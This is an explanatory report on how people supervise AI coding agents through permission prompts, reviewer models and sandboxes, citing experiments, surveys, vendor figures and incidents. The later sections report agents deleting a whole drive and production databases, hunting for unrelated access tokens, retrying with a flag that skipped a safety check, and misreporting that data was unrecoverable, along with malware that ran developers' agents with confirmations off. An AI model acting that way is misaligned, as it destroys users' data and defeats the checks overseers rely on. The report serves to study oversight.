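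On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than a person working alone. But they had nothing at stake, which probably matters more, so 13.6% may well be too low for attentive users working on their own projects. People do catch some real dangers, since the examples used in Anthropic's March test of auto mode included actions that the company's employees had refused.

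It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, while a chart caption quoted by Willison calls them "paid developers". Testers who rarely used a shell would have struggled to recognize a dangerous command, even if they read it carefully.

The 89% applies to obvious dangers, because Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands. That choice favors a model that knows the usual signs of danger. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode's reviewer allowed most of the unauthorized actions it checked when it had to judge whether a vague request covered a particular target.

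The experiment also measured only how often reviewers blocked dangerous actions, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers or auto mode refused in this study. Its March test found few false blocks, but it used an earlier version of auto mode's reviewer.

Anthropic sells the product that performed best in this comparison. Its announcement doesn't list the commands or the instructions given to testers, so other researchers can't use it to repeat the experiment. Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the harmful commands through.

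Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This advice makes sense only if people catch far more than 13.6% of dangerous commands when they deliberately check a few important actions, rather than answer prompts in the middle of other work. The experiment didn't examine whether they do.

### Harm in flagged sessions

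Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a reversible action on local files, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

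Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that caused harm at level 7 or above. Anthropic says the gap appeared at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety system flags. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which caused serious harm. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the share would be 6.3%. If auto mode's own blocks also triggered flags, the system might flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, and the 63 harmful ones would make up 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't say what triggers a flag or what share of sessions the system flags in each mode, so readers can't rule out that the gap comes from flagging alone.

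Users also chose different modes for different work. People who follow Anthropic's advice to check high-stakes changes by hand will use manual approval more often when a mistake could damage something important. Serious harm could then be more common in manual sessions even if manual approval is no worse at preventing it. Session length may have the opposite effect. Anthropic says auto mode lets tasks run longer, which gives an agent more opportunities to do damage.

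The grading could also favor auto mode. If the grader, like the reviewer in March, tended to treat dangerous actions as authorized by the user, it would count some harmful actions as requested and leave them out of the 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't name the grading model or say whether people checked its scores.

The number of sessions is also missing. If there were 100 flagged sessions in each mode, about six would be harmful in one and two in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. The difference would be hard to attribute to chance with several thousand sessions in each mode, but the other problems would remain.

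Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* reported that manual approval was more than twice as likely as auto mode to result in unrequested harm. That goes beyond the data. They describe flagged sessions and can't show that the approval method caused the difference. They do show that serious unrequested harm occurred in sessions where people were approving actions.

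### What people approve outside Anthropic's tests

People did much better in an independent experiment with simpler prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan registered the main analyses before collecting the data.

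One group had to approve or refuse each action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a reviewer model had declined to approve, which included all seven unauthorized ones. The table shows how many people in each group approved the unauthorized actions.

| Unauthorized action | Approved when people saw all 18 actions | Approved when people saw ten |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% |
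| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% |

The first group blocked about 60% of the unauthorized actions and let 94% of the necessary ones run. Excluding the call to the airport, which many people might have welcomed, the group blocked 68% of the unauthorized actions.

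Several features of the study made the unauthorized actions easier to catch than the planted shell command. The prompts described each action in everyday words and gave the amount or the recipient. More than a third of the actions were unauthorized, so participants had frequent reasons to stay alert. Before they started, they had also answered questions about spending, deleting and reading private information, which may have put them on guard. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, written in shell syntax, among otherwise ordinary prompts. The gap between 60% and 13.6% therefore reflects differences between the tasks more than differences between the two groups of people.

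The second group saw fewer prompts but wasn't more careful. This is some evidence against the idea that people review well when a model sends them only the doubtful cases. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the prompts this group saw didn't show that a model had objected.

A third group set its own rules in advance and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an unauthorized action, these participants approved it 67% of the time, so choosing "ask" didn't mean that they would refuse. Those who objected most strongly to an action could have chosen "never" and avoided the prompt, so the people who saw it were probably more willing to approve.

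Professional developers who review their agents' code carefully may be no more careful with approval prompts than other developers. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference is small enough to be chance. Some developers may rely on code review to catch mistakes, but a deleted database or a copied password may leave no trace in the code.

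Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but it doesn't show that learning about incidents makes anyone careless.

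Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 participants doing programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect and sometimes an error that made the tests fail. Participants readily noticed the test failures. They often missed the hidden defects while remaining confident, because they ran only general checks or misread the evidence. The study concerned finished code, but a dangerous permission request is similarly hard to catch, since nothing has failed yet when the prompt appears.

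Developers seem to rely on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described working this way.

### What makes people look more closely

People were approving software requests without reading them long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites three well-known studies. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few people noticed or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people tend to accept a consent dialog out of habit when it resembles familiar ones. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that the effect of a warning depends strongly on its design.

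A warning that interrupts the user seems to work better than one that stays in the background, but not by enough to rely on. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks with an agent that acted against their interests. In one task, hidden text in a résumé made the agent recommend the wrong candidate.

| Warning | Share who noticed something wrong |
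|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task after suspicious output | 25.0% |

Even when the alert stopped them at a suspicious result, three quarters of participants noticed nothing wrong. The alert helped more when the answer was easy to check. In a web search task, the share who noticed the problem rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the alert, but in a travel-booking task it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Some participants took the warnings as a sign that the system was safe. People with technical jobs did no better than others.

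Li and colleagues describe groups of about 100 people for each warning in their method, but their results table lists groups of 183, 60 and 60, so the ranking of the three warnings is more believable than the exact percentages.

More information in the prompt also helps, because even someone who reads every word can miss a danger that the prompt doesn't show. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into `report.csv` and several steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks normal, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing what the file contains.

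An approval prompt can show a shell command without showing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and files, and links 31 of them to prompts like this. One of the commands shown was `python3 setup.py`.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of a prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

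| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

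Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but this is less certain, with an estimated reduction of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment (95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). People also refused slightly more safe requests as the prompts became more detailed. Because half of all the requests were unsafe, people had reason to expect trouble, and they took half a minute over each decision. The study doesn't show how they would respond after dozens of prompts in one afternoon.

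In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line records of code changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. Reading diffs may train people to look at details, or careful people may check both diffs and approval requests closely.

A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a 2026 paper on how people check records of agents' actions, participants missed errors in a list of the steps an agent had taken. A redesigned display raised their confidence, especially when they were wrong. The researchers suspect its green checkmarks contributed, because they also appeared beside requirements the system had wrongly marked as met.

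## How many interruptions will users accept?

No published study appears to have measured how many permission prompts people will accept before they turn them off. To measure this, researchers would have to give similar users different numbers of prompts and record who turned them off. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers tracked how answers changed as prompts accumulated, but it measured how much attention the testers paid, not how many prompts they would tolerate. Users may keep approving prompts for months after they stop reading them, or turn prompts off while still reading every one.

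*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what people prefer. In the study, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game, and corrected the agents' mistakes. In one version the agent asked for a check only at the end, and in the other it also asked along the way. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the extra checks, which also cut the average time per task by 13.5%.

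People therefore don't always want as few interruptions as possible. But the study compared a few checks with a single one, so it doesn't show how many would be too many. Its participants also had real mistakes to find, whereas most permission prompts concern harmless actions. In earlier interviews with eight people, seven disliked checking only at the end. One said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

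### What people's choices reveal

The remaining evidence comes from the settings people choose. Suppose a developer answers 60 prompts in a day and turns on bypass mode that evening. Her choice shows that she preferred bypass mode, as she understood it, to another day with 60 prompts, but she might still have accepted ten prompts a day.

A user's choice also depends on which modes the product offers. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro began building his own version, which sent each action to a small model. According to Vorwerck, the tool approved the routine 90% automatically and sent anything sensitive to a person through Slack. Engineers there hated watching for prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous. If a product offered only prompts and bypass mode, this engineer's choice between them would not have shown that he wanted something in between.

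Deadlines also affect how many interruptions people will accept. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver something, they wouldn't read anything. Another complained of having to click every ten seconds. In the accompanying survey, 31% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. The same person might accept a prompt every few minutes on a live system and none in a disposable container.

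Users who don't know what a command can do will also undervalue the chance to stop it. One interviewee became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, but this may not be typical. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of incidents were no more careful than the rest.

Tolerance also varies between people. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22% of respondents refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time, while 21% approved requests by default, so an average threshold would describe neither group well.

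### How many prompts the products remove

The companies publish figures on how much a feature reduces interruptions. In OpenAI's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went beyond the sandbox, and each of these would have prompted the user in manual approval mode. With Auto-review on, the reviewer refused seven of them. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

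The number of stops therefore fell from 720 to three, a factor of 240, which fits the claim by Trębacz and colleagues that sessions stop for human approval "roughly 200x less often". Because three is such a small count, one more stop would have lowered the factor to 180. OpenAI also notes that the ratios depend on the task, the environment and the user's sandbox configuration.

The baseline in this comparison already includes a sandbox. If a user had to approve all 10,000 actions, the sandbox would remove 9,280 prompts and the reviewer 717. Few products would prompt for every action, since many are probably harmless reads, but the sandbox may well remove more prompts than the reviewer.

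The baseline of 720 may also be too high for people who have saved a broad rule, as a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had done for `python`. Auto-review may benefit them mainly by checking commands that would otherwise have run unchecked.

Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, "across all Claude Code usage". She doesn't explain how Anthropic calculated this or what counts as an interruption. If it is an average, a few long runs could produce most of the increase. For example, if an agent used to work for five minutes at a time, and nine of its next ten stretches also last five minutes but the tenth lasts seven hours, the average rises to 46.5 minutes, about nine times longer.

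Anthropic published the figure a week before auto mode became the default on its main plans. Until then, most people using auto mode did so because they or their employers had chosen it, and some chose it because they wanted long unattended runs.

The figures for sandboxing are older and also come with little explanation. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Cursor's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, 2026) reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

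The next table converts each claim into the number of interruptions left for every 100 before the change.

| Feature | Company's figure | Left out of 100 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Auto-review | Roughly 200 times fewer stops | 0.5 | Manual approval, with the sandbox on |
| Claude Code auto mode | Nine times longer between interruptions | 11, for the same working time | The previous default |
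| Claude Code sandbox | 84% fewer permission prompts | 16 | Use without the sandbox, apparently |
| Cursor sandbox | 40% fewer stops | 60 | Agents without the sandbox |

The gap between the two sandboxes doesn't show that Anthropic's is better. Anthropic counted permission prompts, while Cursor counted stops, which may have had other causes. Some of Cursor's unsandboxed agents may also have run everything without asking, which would have left fewer interruptions for a sandbox to remove. Claude Code, by contrast, asked before most commands at the time.

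None of the companies says how many prompts a typical user saw before and after. An 84% reduction could be from 100 prompts a day to 16, or from ten to about two, so the percentages don't show whether the remaining prompts are few enough for people to keep reading them.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

A simple model can at least estimate which prompts are worth showing. A prompt pays for itself when:

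chance of harm × chance the user catches it × loss > cost of the interruption

If each prompt takes the user 20 seconds and one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer spends 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours, for each harmful action stopped. Prompting is then worthwhile only if the average harmful action would do more harm than losing that much time. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, spends about 41 hours for each one stopped.

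Both inputs are assumptions, and the result changes in proportion to each of them.

| Cost of a prompt | Harmful actions | Break-even loss, perfect reviewer | Break-even loss, 13.6% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 in 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 41 hours |
| 5 seconds | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 hours | 10 hours |
| 60 seconds | 1 in 1,000 | 17 hours | 123 hours |
| 20 seconds | 1 in 100 | 33 minutes | 4 hours |
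| 20 seconds | 1 in 10,000 | 56 hours | About 410 hours |

Under the first row's assumptions, a mistake that loses an afternoon's work doesn't justify a prompt, even with a perfect reviewer. A mistake that destroys a live database could easily lose a company more than 41 hours of work, so prompting would be worthwhile even if the reviewer missed most of the dangerous requests. The chance of harm also varies between actions. A routine test run probably has far less than a one in 1,000 chance of causing harm, and a change to a live database may have more. The model therefore supports prompting for particular kinds of action more than it supports any overall number of prompts.

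Someone who reads the request could plausibly take 20 seconds. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers given a short description took a median of 16 seconds and caught 45% of unsafe requests. When the description also stated the action's combined effect, they took 33 seconds and caught 76%. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the extra 17 seconds per request are worthwhile only if a harmful action loses the user more than about 15 hours on average. This calculation leaves out the safe requests that volunteers refused. It also depends on users being as alert as the volunteers were in an experiment where half the requests were unsafe.

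A prompt can delay the work much longer if nobody sees it. If an agent asks a question at 10:05 p.m. and its user returns at 8 a.m., the work is delayed by nearly ten hours, even though answering takes only 20 seconds. Whether the delay matters depends on how urgently the user needs the result.

A prompt is also less valuable if a reviewer model already checks the same action. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six of the 1,053 dangerous commands that auto mode would have missed. If people also had to approve every action, the break-even loss for their extra contribution would be about 975 hours. This estimate is rough because it is based on just six catches.

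So far the model treats each prompt separately, but many prompts in a row may wear down the user's attention. Suppose an agent will propose one database change that has a 1% chance of causing a 100-hour loss. Reviewing it would save an average of about ten minutes of work if the user catches 17% of dangerous requests, as the testers did early in a session. At the 5% rate that Anthropic found after 50 or more prompts, the average saving is three minutes. Putting 50 trivial prompts before the database change would add about 17 minutes of clicking and reduce the average saving by about seven minutes. The seven-minute reduction assumes that the earlier prompts caused the decline, which the experiment didn't establish.

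The model also measures every loss in hours, which works better for a deleted file than for a leaked customer record. The person who answers the prompts may not be the one who bears the loss. An engineer who compares her own time with her own risk could reasonably turn prompts off even though her employer, which would have to deal with a breach, wants them on.

Zhou and colleagues use a more detailed model to decide where in a task an agent should ask for a check. The model adds up the expected time to confirm the work, find the first mistake and redo everything after it, then picks the checkpoints that minimize the total. In one five-step example, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right and an 85% to 90% chance on each of the others. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the model places checks after the second, third and fifth steps. It skips the fourth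 because the agent is more reliable by then and checking every step would waste time.

This approach suits tasks like filling a shopping cart, where the agent can go back and fix a mistake. It assumes that the only harm from a wrong step is the time spent finding and redoing it, so it can't determine when an agent should ask before sending an email or deleting data with no backup.

### Interrupting instead of approving

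Users can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stopping it when something looks wrong. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, people with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Because experienced users also auto-approved more of their sessions, Anthropic concludes that they moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed.

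According to a heading in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

Some of the increase may come from the change of mode. A user in manual mode can stop an unwanted command by answering No, while a user with prompts off has to interrupt. Suppose two users each object in 9% of turns. If the one in manual mode answers No to nearly half of these at the prompt, she interrupts in only 5% of turns, although both supervise the agent equally closely. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

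The reasons for interrupting also matter. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions.

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The requirements had changed | 5% |

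Correcting an agent is a form of supervision, but users who interrupt because it has stalled, or because they already have what they need, aren't preventing a mistake. If the 32% figure also holds for experienced users, they interrupt with corrections or context in about 3% of turns. The listed reasons don't include stopping a dangerous action, but they cover only about two-thirds of interruptions, and some corrections may have prevented damage.

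Interruptions also work better against mistakes that unfold slowly. A user who watches an agent rewrite the wrong part of a program has several minutes to stop it, but a command that deletes a folder or force-pushes a branch can finish before the user has read it. The higher interruption rate is therefore reasonable evidence that many experienced users pay attention to the direction of the agent's work, but weak evidence that they could stop a single harmful command.

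Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude. The fall in interventions is compatible with the rise from 5% to 9%, because that rise is per turn and compares new users with experienced ones, while the fall is per session and tracks one company over time. The simplest explanation for the fall is that a better agent needed less help. Staff would also have intervened less if they had begun to watch less closely, and the figures don't show how much each explanation contributed.

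In Salerno and colleagues' survey of developers, 69% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. At least 9% must therefore have done both, presumably at different times or on different tasks. In addition, 42% sometimes skipped the agent's account of its reasoning because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information. Supervision of this kind is intermittent, so an agent can make a serious mistake while nobody is watching.

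An agent can still interrupt users with questions after they turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude's most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), while only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. A user may welcome a question about which approach to take but resent being asked to approve `npm test`, so a single count of interruptions would combine two different experiences.

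### Complaints from Cursor users

Some users seem to want control as well as fewer prompts. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company chose a sandbox over a very detailed allowlist so that agents could run commands automatically with fewer interactions. Several people complained on Cursor's forum that the change had taken away their control.

*No option to use allowlist without sandbox* is a thread started by a Cursor user whose January 2026 version let them approve each command themselves, run commands in the sandbox or run everything without asking. The earlier option, which let the agent run only listed commands without approval, seemed to be gone. The user argued that allowlists and sandboxes solve different problems, and didn't want a model running code without approval even in a sandbox. Another user couldn't use the sandbox because their project needed private package servers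 and they didn't want to give Cursor the login details. They said removing the allowlist entirely would be a "deal breaker".

The setting also confused people. In *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, a user left the list empty, asked for a harmless `echo` command and saw it run without approval, although the settings page still showed the list as active. Cursor confirmed that the sandbox was meant to replace the allowlist and agreed that the page was confusing. One commenter wanted control over when the agent requests permission, "with or without the sandbox", because an agent can make a mess of a local git branch even without network access. The sandbox couldn't prevent that because the branch was inside the folder the agent was allowed to change.

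These users didn't want to approve every action. In *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, JenC called approving everything "too annoying" and running everything "unsafe". JenC wanted to keep separate allowlists for commands, external tools and websites without using the sandbox, where many operations failed. *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous* also rejected approving every command, because doing so defeats the purpose of an agent. The user who posted it had opened the computer's entire file system as the project folder, so the sandbox's boundary enclosed nearly everything it was supposed to protect.

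The four threads show that some people care about which actions prompt them as well as how many. The survey by Salerno and colleagues supports this, with 56% of respondents wanting finer control over permissions or resources. The threads can't show how common these views are, because satisfied users rarely post on a support forum. At the time, Cursor users could bring back the old allowlist with a setting called Legacy Terminal Tool. The current Allowlist mode works with the sandbox on or off, which gives the posters most of what they asked for. However, Cursor stopped offering Ask Every Time to new users in May 2026.

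### Windows and Android

Operating systems faced the same problem before coding agents did. Windows Vista, released in 2007, introduced User Account Control, which asked for confirmation before a change that needed administrator rights. It often asked when users were changing Windows settings themselves, and many found it irritating. Windows 7 added a slider with four levels. At the default level, it no longer asked about most changes that users made to Windows settings, but it still asked when other programs tried to change the computer.

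Coding agents can only partly copy Windows' approach. Windows could drop many prompts because the user had just started the action, whereas an agent chooses most of its own commands. A reviewer model has to infer from the conversation which actions the user asked for.

In 2015, Android began asking for sensitive permissions, such as camera access, when an app first needed them instead of all at once during installation. Android normally remembers the answer, which keeps the number of prompts low because apps request permissions from a fairly short list. An agent can write a new command at every step, so asking only the first time a command appears would still produce many prompts unless each answer covered a broad category of commands.

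A remembered answer can also remain in force after the user's situation has changed. Salerno and colleagues cite research showing that people's preferences about Android permissions depend on context. Someone might let a map app use their location while driving but not while the app is in the background. Android later added a way to grant some permissions only once, which protects against this problem but means the user sees another prompt the next time.

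## What has gone wrong when agents acted without asking?

Coding agents have deleted live databases and everything on a user's D: drive, and malware has used developers' own agents to look for secrets. Some users had turned off confirmations. In other cases the permission mode is unknown, or the user agreed to the action that did the damage.

### A deleted drive

On 27 November 2025, Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted the entire D: drive of a photographer in Greece. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies him only as Tassos M. He was building a program to rate and sort photos. According to Windows Central, its server needed a restart, and he asked the agent to clear the server's cache (temporary files) first.

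Tassos had authorized the agent to delete a cache. He had chosen Turbo mode, a bypass mode in which Antigravity runs commands without asking. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything on the drive instead of one folder. The `/q` option turns off Windows' own request for confirmation, and nothing checked whether the command deleted only the cache.

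The files didn't go to the Recycle Bin, and Tassos couldn't recover them, but he had copies of most on another drive. He wrote on Reddit that he shared responsibility with the tool's creator. Google told The Register that it was investigating. The details come from Tassos, who also published a video of the agent's console.

### A deletion the user agreed to

In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live systems behind the course platform at DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering and machine learning online. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, gives a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

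Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers, databases and networks. Terraform lists what it manages in a state file, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list. He wanted to add a new website to the setup that already ran the course platform, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude recommended keeping the two separate, but he told it to combine them.

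Grigorev's Terraform state file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and planned to create about a hundred items instead of five or six. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he was using bypass mode, so the agent began carrying out the plan while he was still wondering about the number. He stopped the agent, then told it to delete only the duplicates, show him a list first and leave production alone.

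During this cleanup, Grigorev copied an archive from the old computer and told the agent about it. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the one describing the live platform, and Grigorev didn't notice. When the agent proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish, he thought it made sense and let it run.

The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get a quick response, he had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to his bill.

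Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake produced the duplicates, but the live platform kept running until the agent swapped the state file and Grigorev accepted the command that destroyed the platform. Grigorev doesn't blame Claude. He had forbidden any change to production, but he believed the command would remove only the duplicates.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

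PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how an agent deleted the company's production data. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it had a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. A single request deleted the volume and the backups in it, which Crane says took nine seconds.

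Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Crane doesn't say which run mode Cursor was in, so the command may have run without a prompt or matched an allow rule, or someone may have approved it.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the companies reconstruct the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

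The two companies disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token gave full access, while Abdelwahab says Railway offered narrower tokens but didn't make it obvious which to choose. Either way, the token allowed far more than managing domains. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but deletion requests sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway extended the delay to those requests the same week.

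When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but the model generated the explanation after the event, and it may not describe what led to the deletion. Such explanations can also be false. The Register describes a case from the summer of 2025 in which the coding service Replit deleted a customer's production database and reported that it couldn't restore the data. The customer then restored it with a rollback.

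### Malware that used developers' agents

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool installed about 6 million times a week. The versions stayed online for four hours, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account. The malware searched developers' computers for sensitive data, tried to use installed agents such as Claude and Gemini, and posted the data it found to public GitHub repositories.

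The security company Wiz found that the malware started these agents with confirmations turned off. Wiz saw the agents carry out the malware's instructions in hundreds of cases, although the AI companies' safeguards sometimes intervened. The developers had authorized, at most, the installation of a package. Because the malware set the permission mode for the sessions it started, developers who normally answered every prompt by hand were as exposed as those who had turned prompts off.

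GitHub disabled the attackers' repositories the next day, but the stolen secrets were still compromised. Hackers later used them to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 6,700 Private Repositories Made Public in Nx Supply Chain Attack*, which cites Wiz. It is unclear how much the agents contributed, since the malware also searched for secrets without them.

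### Incidents and near misses at Anthropic

Anthropic's internal log of mistakes by overeager agents includes deleting remote branches, uploading an access token and attempting to change a production database. Anthropic doesn't say which permission modes the agents were using, how much damage they did or how it was repaired.

Anthropic also adapted examples from the log to show what auto mode should block. In one, an agent's login failed partway through a task, and it began searching configuration files for other access tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. Another agent prepared to share a script for debugging by posting it on a code-sharing service. When a safety check failed during a deployment, a third agent retried with an option that skipped the check.

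Auto mode is the default for Anthropic's own staff, and Anthropic describes three actions that it blocked there:

- An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of containers on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
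- An agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full administrative control.

In each case, the agent then found a safer way or asked the user. The examples show that auto mode can stop serious mistakes by Anthropic's own agents, but not how often it does. Anthropic picked three successes for the announcement of its new default and doesn't say how many dangerous actions got through.

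### Which safeguard would have helped?

The table gives a judgment for each safeguard in the four cases with the best evidence. None of the people involved tested these alternatives.

| Safeguard | Antigravity | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | Nx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Perhaps | At an earlier step | Perhaps | No |
| Deny rule | Yes, for the delete command | Yes, for `terraform destroy` | Only if it covered `curl` | Only for the agents' part |
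| Sandbox | Yes, unless the project folder was the whole drive | No | Only if it blocked Railway | Only if the installation ran inside it |
| Reviewer model | Probably | Uncertain | Probably | No |
| Narrower credentials | No | Yes | Yes | Less damage later |
| Independent backup | Yes, for most files | Yes | Yes | No |

A prompt for `terraform destroy` would probably not have saved Grigorev's database, because he wanted the command to run. Prompts at two earlier steps had a better chance. One would have held up the plan to create a hundred new items while he worked out what was wrong, so he would have had no duplicates to clean up. The other would have shown him the agent unpacking the archive, but that looks routine, and people tend to approve such requests quickly.

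An approval prompt would have shown Tassos a short command that named his whole drive, but he isn't a developer and might not have known what it meant. A prompt at PocketOS would have contained the word `volumeDelete`, which is a good reason to refuse when nobody has asked for a deletion. But it would have identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so a user who believed the volume belonged to staging could still have approved the deletion.

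Programs often have their own confirmation prompts, and agents can skip those too. Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for a "yes". According to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, so he was never asked to confirm a list that would have included his production database.

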